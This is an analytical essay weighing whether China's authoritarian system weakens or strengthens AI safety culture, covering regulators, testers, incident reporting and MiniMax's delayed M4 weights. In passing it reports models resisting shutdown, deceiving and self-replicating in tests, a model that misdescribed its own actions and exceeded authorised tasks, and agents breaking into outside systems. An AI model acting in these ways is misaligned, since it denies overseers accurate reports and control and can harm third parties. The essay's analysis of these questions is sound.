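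## What the institutions can show about authoritarian safety culture

The Chinese government could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it has not publicly done so over a frontier risk. Pessimists about authoritarian rule would expect this, because they think officials hear about dangers too late or prefer to ignore them. Optimists can reply that no Chinese model has yet been dangerous enough to stop. The rest of China's record supports parts of both arguments.

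### Why authoritarian rule might make AI less safe

Drexel and Kelley's argument about China comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authoritarian rule punishes people who deliver bad news.
2. Safety depends on bad news reaching someone who can act on it.
3. AI developers in China are subject to authoritarian rule.
4. Chinese developers will therefore handle frontier risk worse than developers in democracies.

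Their evidence for the first premise comes from public health. Kelley told Joe Webster that doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID in Wuhan had faced harassment, detention and attempts to discredit them. The same had happened to people who warned about SARS in 2002 and about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. Anyone thinking of speaking out could therefore expect to face a severe backlash and change little. Kelley also thought the Chinese public would remain unusually optimistic about AI, because the country's media do not discuss the lessons of technological failures.

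In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Drexel and Caleb Withers went further, calling the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of these risks. They gave much the same reasons as Drexel and Kelley, but added that countries slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up. That last reason would apply equally to a democracy that was slightly behind.

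### Why a controlling state might be careful

The opposing argument starts from the same features of the party-state:

1. The party-state fears disorder, and an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.
2. The party-state can stop a company quickly.
3. A government that fears a danger and can stop the people creating it will usually do so in time.
4. China will therefore prevent loss of control at least as well as democracies do.

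Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI escaping human control, as well as losing control of information and disruption to work and education. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* interprets China's emergency planning as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters as destructive as a major natural disaster. AI Safety in China describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, that proposes international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that the government can certainly stop companies from releasing model weights, "whether through legal or other means".

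The optimists' argument is weakest in assuming that the government will act in time. Officials cannot stop a dangerous model if they do not know that it is dangerous. Both arguments therefore depend heavily on whether an engineer in Beijing or Shanghai who finds something alarming can report it to someone with the authority and the will to stop the project.

### The record on the five markers

| Marker | What the Chinese record shows | Strength of the evidence |
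|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a project | The CAC can keep chatbots offline, and Z.AI briefly delayed the weights of GLM-5.3. No regulator has publicly stopped a model over a frontier risk. | Strong that the power exists, weak on whether officials would use it for frontier risk |
| Independence of those who check | Most testers have ties to ministries or developers, yet several have published unflattering results. | Strong on the ties, moderate on how much they matter |
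| Open reporting of bad news | Companies report serious network incidents to officials, and the public sees little. | Strong on public reporting, weak on what employees tell their managers |
| Resources set against production pressure | ByteDance has announced a safety department, and developers complain that computing power is scarce. | Very weak, because companies publish few figures |
| Learning from incidents | TC260 added reported shutdown failures to its framework, and MiniMax says it strengthened its internal security after M4's tests. | Moderate on written rules, weak on daily practice |

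#### Whether officials punish bad news about AI

So far there is little public sign that China punishes its AI researchers for reporting bad news. They have published alarming results about shutdown, deception and self-replication, including some about the country's best-known models. The premise that authoritarian rule punishes bad news is therefore too broad.

But the people in Kelley's examples raised the alarm after others had begun to fall ill, when officials already had a failure to hide. The Chinese findings about AI mostly concern harm that might happen, and they mildly embarrass developers rather than officials. A much harder test would come if a Chinese model disabled a hospital's computers and an employee revealed that a regulator had ignored a warning.

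Condoleezza Rice's narrower prediction, that officials would hide an accident, is better supported than the prediction that China will have more accidents. Her prediction assumes only that officials will behave as they did in earlier crises, and the rules already let them keep incident reports from the public. The prediction of more accidents also assumes that bad news fails to reach the people building the models, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether it does.

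#### How far bad news has to travel

Reason's work on reporting and the history of nuclear power support the premise that safety depends on people reporting bad news. Robert Sumwalt, of the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites the IAEA's conclusion that the deficient safety culture behind Chernobyl extended throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants. A warning could fail to get through in any of these organisations.

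However, a warning can prevent an accident without becoming public. An engineer may only need to convince a manager, and a regulator can act on a confidential report. China's incident rules provide for such reports when networks are seriously harmed, but perhaps not when a model resists shutdown in a laboratory.

Open weights provide another route for outside scrutiny, since researchers anywhere can download DeepSeek's models and test them. Foreign scientists could not test Soviet reactors this way. China's preference for open models thus makes up for some of its companies' secrecy, though only after release.

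#### How much the political system determines

All Chinese developers are subject to the party-state, but they have behaved differently. In 2026 Z.AI delayed a release, Moonshot removed dangerous material from its training data, and DeepSeek published a risk policy. These differences suggest that the political system does not fully determine a company's safety culture.

Reason (1997) argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that the most effective remedies concern the conditions in which people work, which managers and regulators can change. A Chinese company could therefore build a better safety culture than its political surroundings would suggest. But a manager who promises not to punish an engineer for reporting a failed test cannot guarantee that the police will leave the engineer alone if the report becomes public. Alex Colville of the China Media Project likewise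 argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

#### Whether motive and power are enough

Chinese officials can stop a model's release, and their statements suggest they have a motive to do so. They still allowed companies to publish the weights of leading models such as Kimi K3, apparently because they considered the risk acceptable. They may have been right, since these models were behind the best American ones. They may also have known too little about the models, or cared more about the commercial and diplomatic benefits.

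Fear of political disorder may restrain frontier models less than the optimists expect. Webster doubts that officials will restrict open weights to stop dissidents from using them, because China already checks the identity of internet users and monitors the platforms where dissidents could reach a large audience. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. If so, the party-state's motive for restraining frontier AI is similar to that of any government that needs to protect its power grids and banks, and has little to do with authoritarian rule.

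The markers for independence and resources are relevant to whether officials would learn of a danger in time. Testers who have no right to see a model before its release will often find dangers late, however honest they are. Developers do not reveal how much they spend on looking for dangers. MiniMax (2026) reports that 30–40% of its research and development computing power goes to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluation combined. But evaluation includes measuring how well a model writes code or designs games, so the share used for safety could be large or close to zero.

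DeepSeek's risk policy is also weak evidence that the company learned from a bad result and changed course. ChinaTechNews points out that the policy followed Concordia AI's shutdown results by about a week. That is too short a time to write such a policy, so DeepSeek had probably been working on it already, perhaps with early knowledge of the results. This is still a good sign of preparation.

### Why the evidence supports only modest conclusions

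#### Documents are cheap

A careful company and one that only wants to look careful can both publish a risk policy. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that 80% of careful companies would publish a policy, and 60% of the others would too. These numbers are invented, but they show how little a document can settle. After seeing the policy, the observer should raise the probability that the company is careful from 50% to only about 57%:

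0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Cancelling a finished product because of a safety test is much more expensive. Suppose 20% of careful companies would do it at some point, compared with 4% of the others. A cancellation would then raise the probability that a company is careful from 50% to about 83%, but the lack of one would lower it only to about 45%, because most careful companies would never cancel a product either. The absence of dramatic action in China is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

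The same caution applies to official frameworks and speeches. When Kelley asked in 2023 whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", the country had few AI safety documents. It now has many more, but a government putting on a show would also have produced them. Writing about DeepSeek's policy for a Chinese business outlet, 刘 raised a similar doubt about companies, saying it remained to be seen whether they would strictly enforce their own safety promises, especially when these conflicted with commercial interests.

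#### Much of the evidence is unpublished

Outsiders cannot see the CAC's test questions, most developers' safety results or the discussions before a release, so they might be unaware of both serious precautions and serious failures.

Even well-informed visitors can come away with different impressions, as Graylin and colleagues' account of the July 2026 conference in Shanghai shows. Paul Triolo saw a major change in Chinese thinking within a year, and heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin heard that regulators were still mainly concerned with content, and concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make progress.

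Both could be right, because Triolo was mainly describing the institutes that study AI risk, while Graylin was describing developers and regulators. Graylin's account is more useful for predicting whether anyone would stop a dangerous model, since developers and regulators would have to make that decision.

#### The record is short and covers one country

China's main rules for generative AI date from July 2023, so the record covers little more than three years. Reason (1998) wrote in *Achieving a safe culture* that safety cultures evolve gradually in response to local conditions, past events, leaders and the mood of the workforce. China's AI industry has had few serious public accidents to learn from, and DeepSeek's committee has barely begun its work. A judgement made in 2026 may therefore reflect the industry's youth more than the political system around it.

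China is also a single case. It differs from the United States in its access to chips, its reliance on open weights and the age of its leading AI companies, as well as in its form of government, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of the political system. Comparing AI with aviation or nuclear power within China would help a little, because the form of government would stay the same. It could show whether the party-state can build a strong safety culture, but not whether it has done so in AI.

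#### Chinese developers were behind

For most of this period, American companies had the most capable models. MiniMax itself claims only that M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. A developer that trails the leaders has had less need for caution, and its promises about the most dangerous models have required it to give up little.

Drexel and Withers's point about catching up supports the opposite view, since a company that is behind may cut corners to close the gap. If Chinese developers take the lead and keep their precautions, the optimists will have a much stronger case. If they drop those precautions as the gap closes, being behind will better explain their caution in 2026.

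#### American companies share many of the faults

Racing, weak pledges and checks by a company's own staff exist in the United States as well as in China, though they are often treated as signs of authoritarian carelessness. CNAS lists competitive pressure, deficient safety cultures and underinvestment in safety research among the general conditions that make AI dangerous. A fault found in both countries cannot be strong evidence about the effect of China's political system.

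Democracy has not prevented such faults either. Three months before Chernobyl, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew. In one account that Sumwalt quotes, managers suppressed information about dangerous seals to keep to the launch schedule. Other accounts hold that they had grown used to the danger. In either case, NASA launched despite warnings, though a presidential commission later investigated the accident in public. *Challenger* is therefore better evidence for Rice's belief that democracies expose their accidents than for Drexel and Kelley's belief that they have fewer of them.

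### Three explanations for one delayed release

MiniMax's release of M4 shows how hard it is to infer a company's motive from a precaution. In early December 2026, MiniMax began selling access to the model through its coding service and API. But it plans to publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

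MiniMax may sincerely be worried, given the hacking ability M4 showed in its tests. But customers could pay to use M4 before the evaluations were complete. The company may have judged, though, that the public version was safe enough to host but not yet to give away.

The delay also makes commercial sense. TechNode reports that MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Once the weights are public, other companies may be able to run M4 and charge less, so each week of delay protects MiniMax's income. MiniMax already had a hosted business before M4, and it directed users to its own coding service when it launched the open-weight model M3.

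A political explanation fits equally well. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than the two trillion that Yuyuan Tantian gave as an example threshold in the draft export controls. MiniMax may be waiting for officials to approve the release, or trying to show that it can regulate itself. Ma reported that MiniMax also reserved some of M4's abilities for approved research institutions in China, which would please officials who want to keep sensitive technology in the country.

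It would be most useful to see what MiniMax does if an outside evaluator finds a serious fault. The sincere explanation would gain support if the company published the finding, withheld the weights past its own deadline and restricted the paid service until it had fixed the fault. If M4 passed and MiniMax kept selling access without releasing the weights, the commercial explanation would be more plausible. A release soon after official approval, whatever the test results, would suggest a political explanation. Outsiders would need the evaluator's report and the dates of approval and release to tell these cases apart.

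An American case came closer to providing such evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it had become worse in two kinds of safety test. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised. Concern for safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive, because its reputation had suffered after its agents broke into outside systems that summer. But it gave up a product it could have sold, and the public learned which tests had gone badly. No Chinese developer has publicly done the same over a frontier risk.
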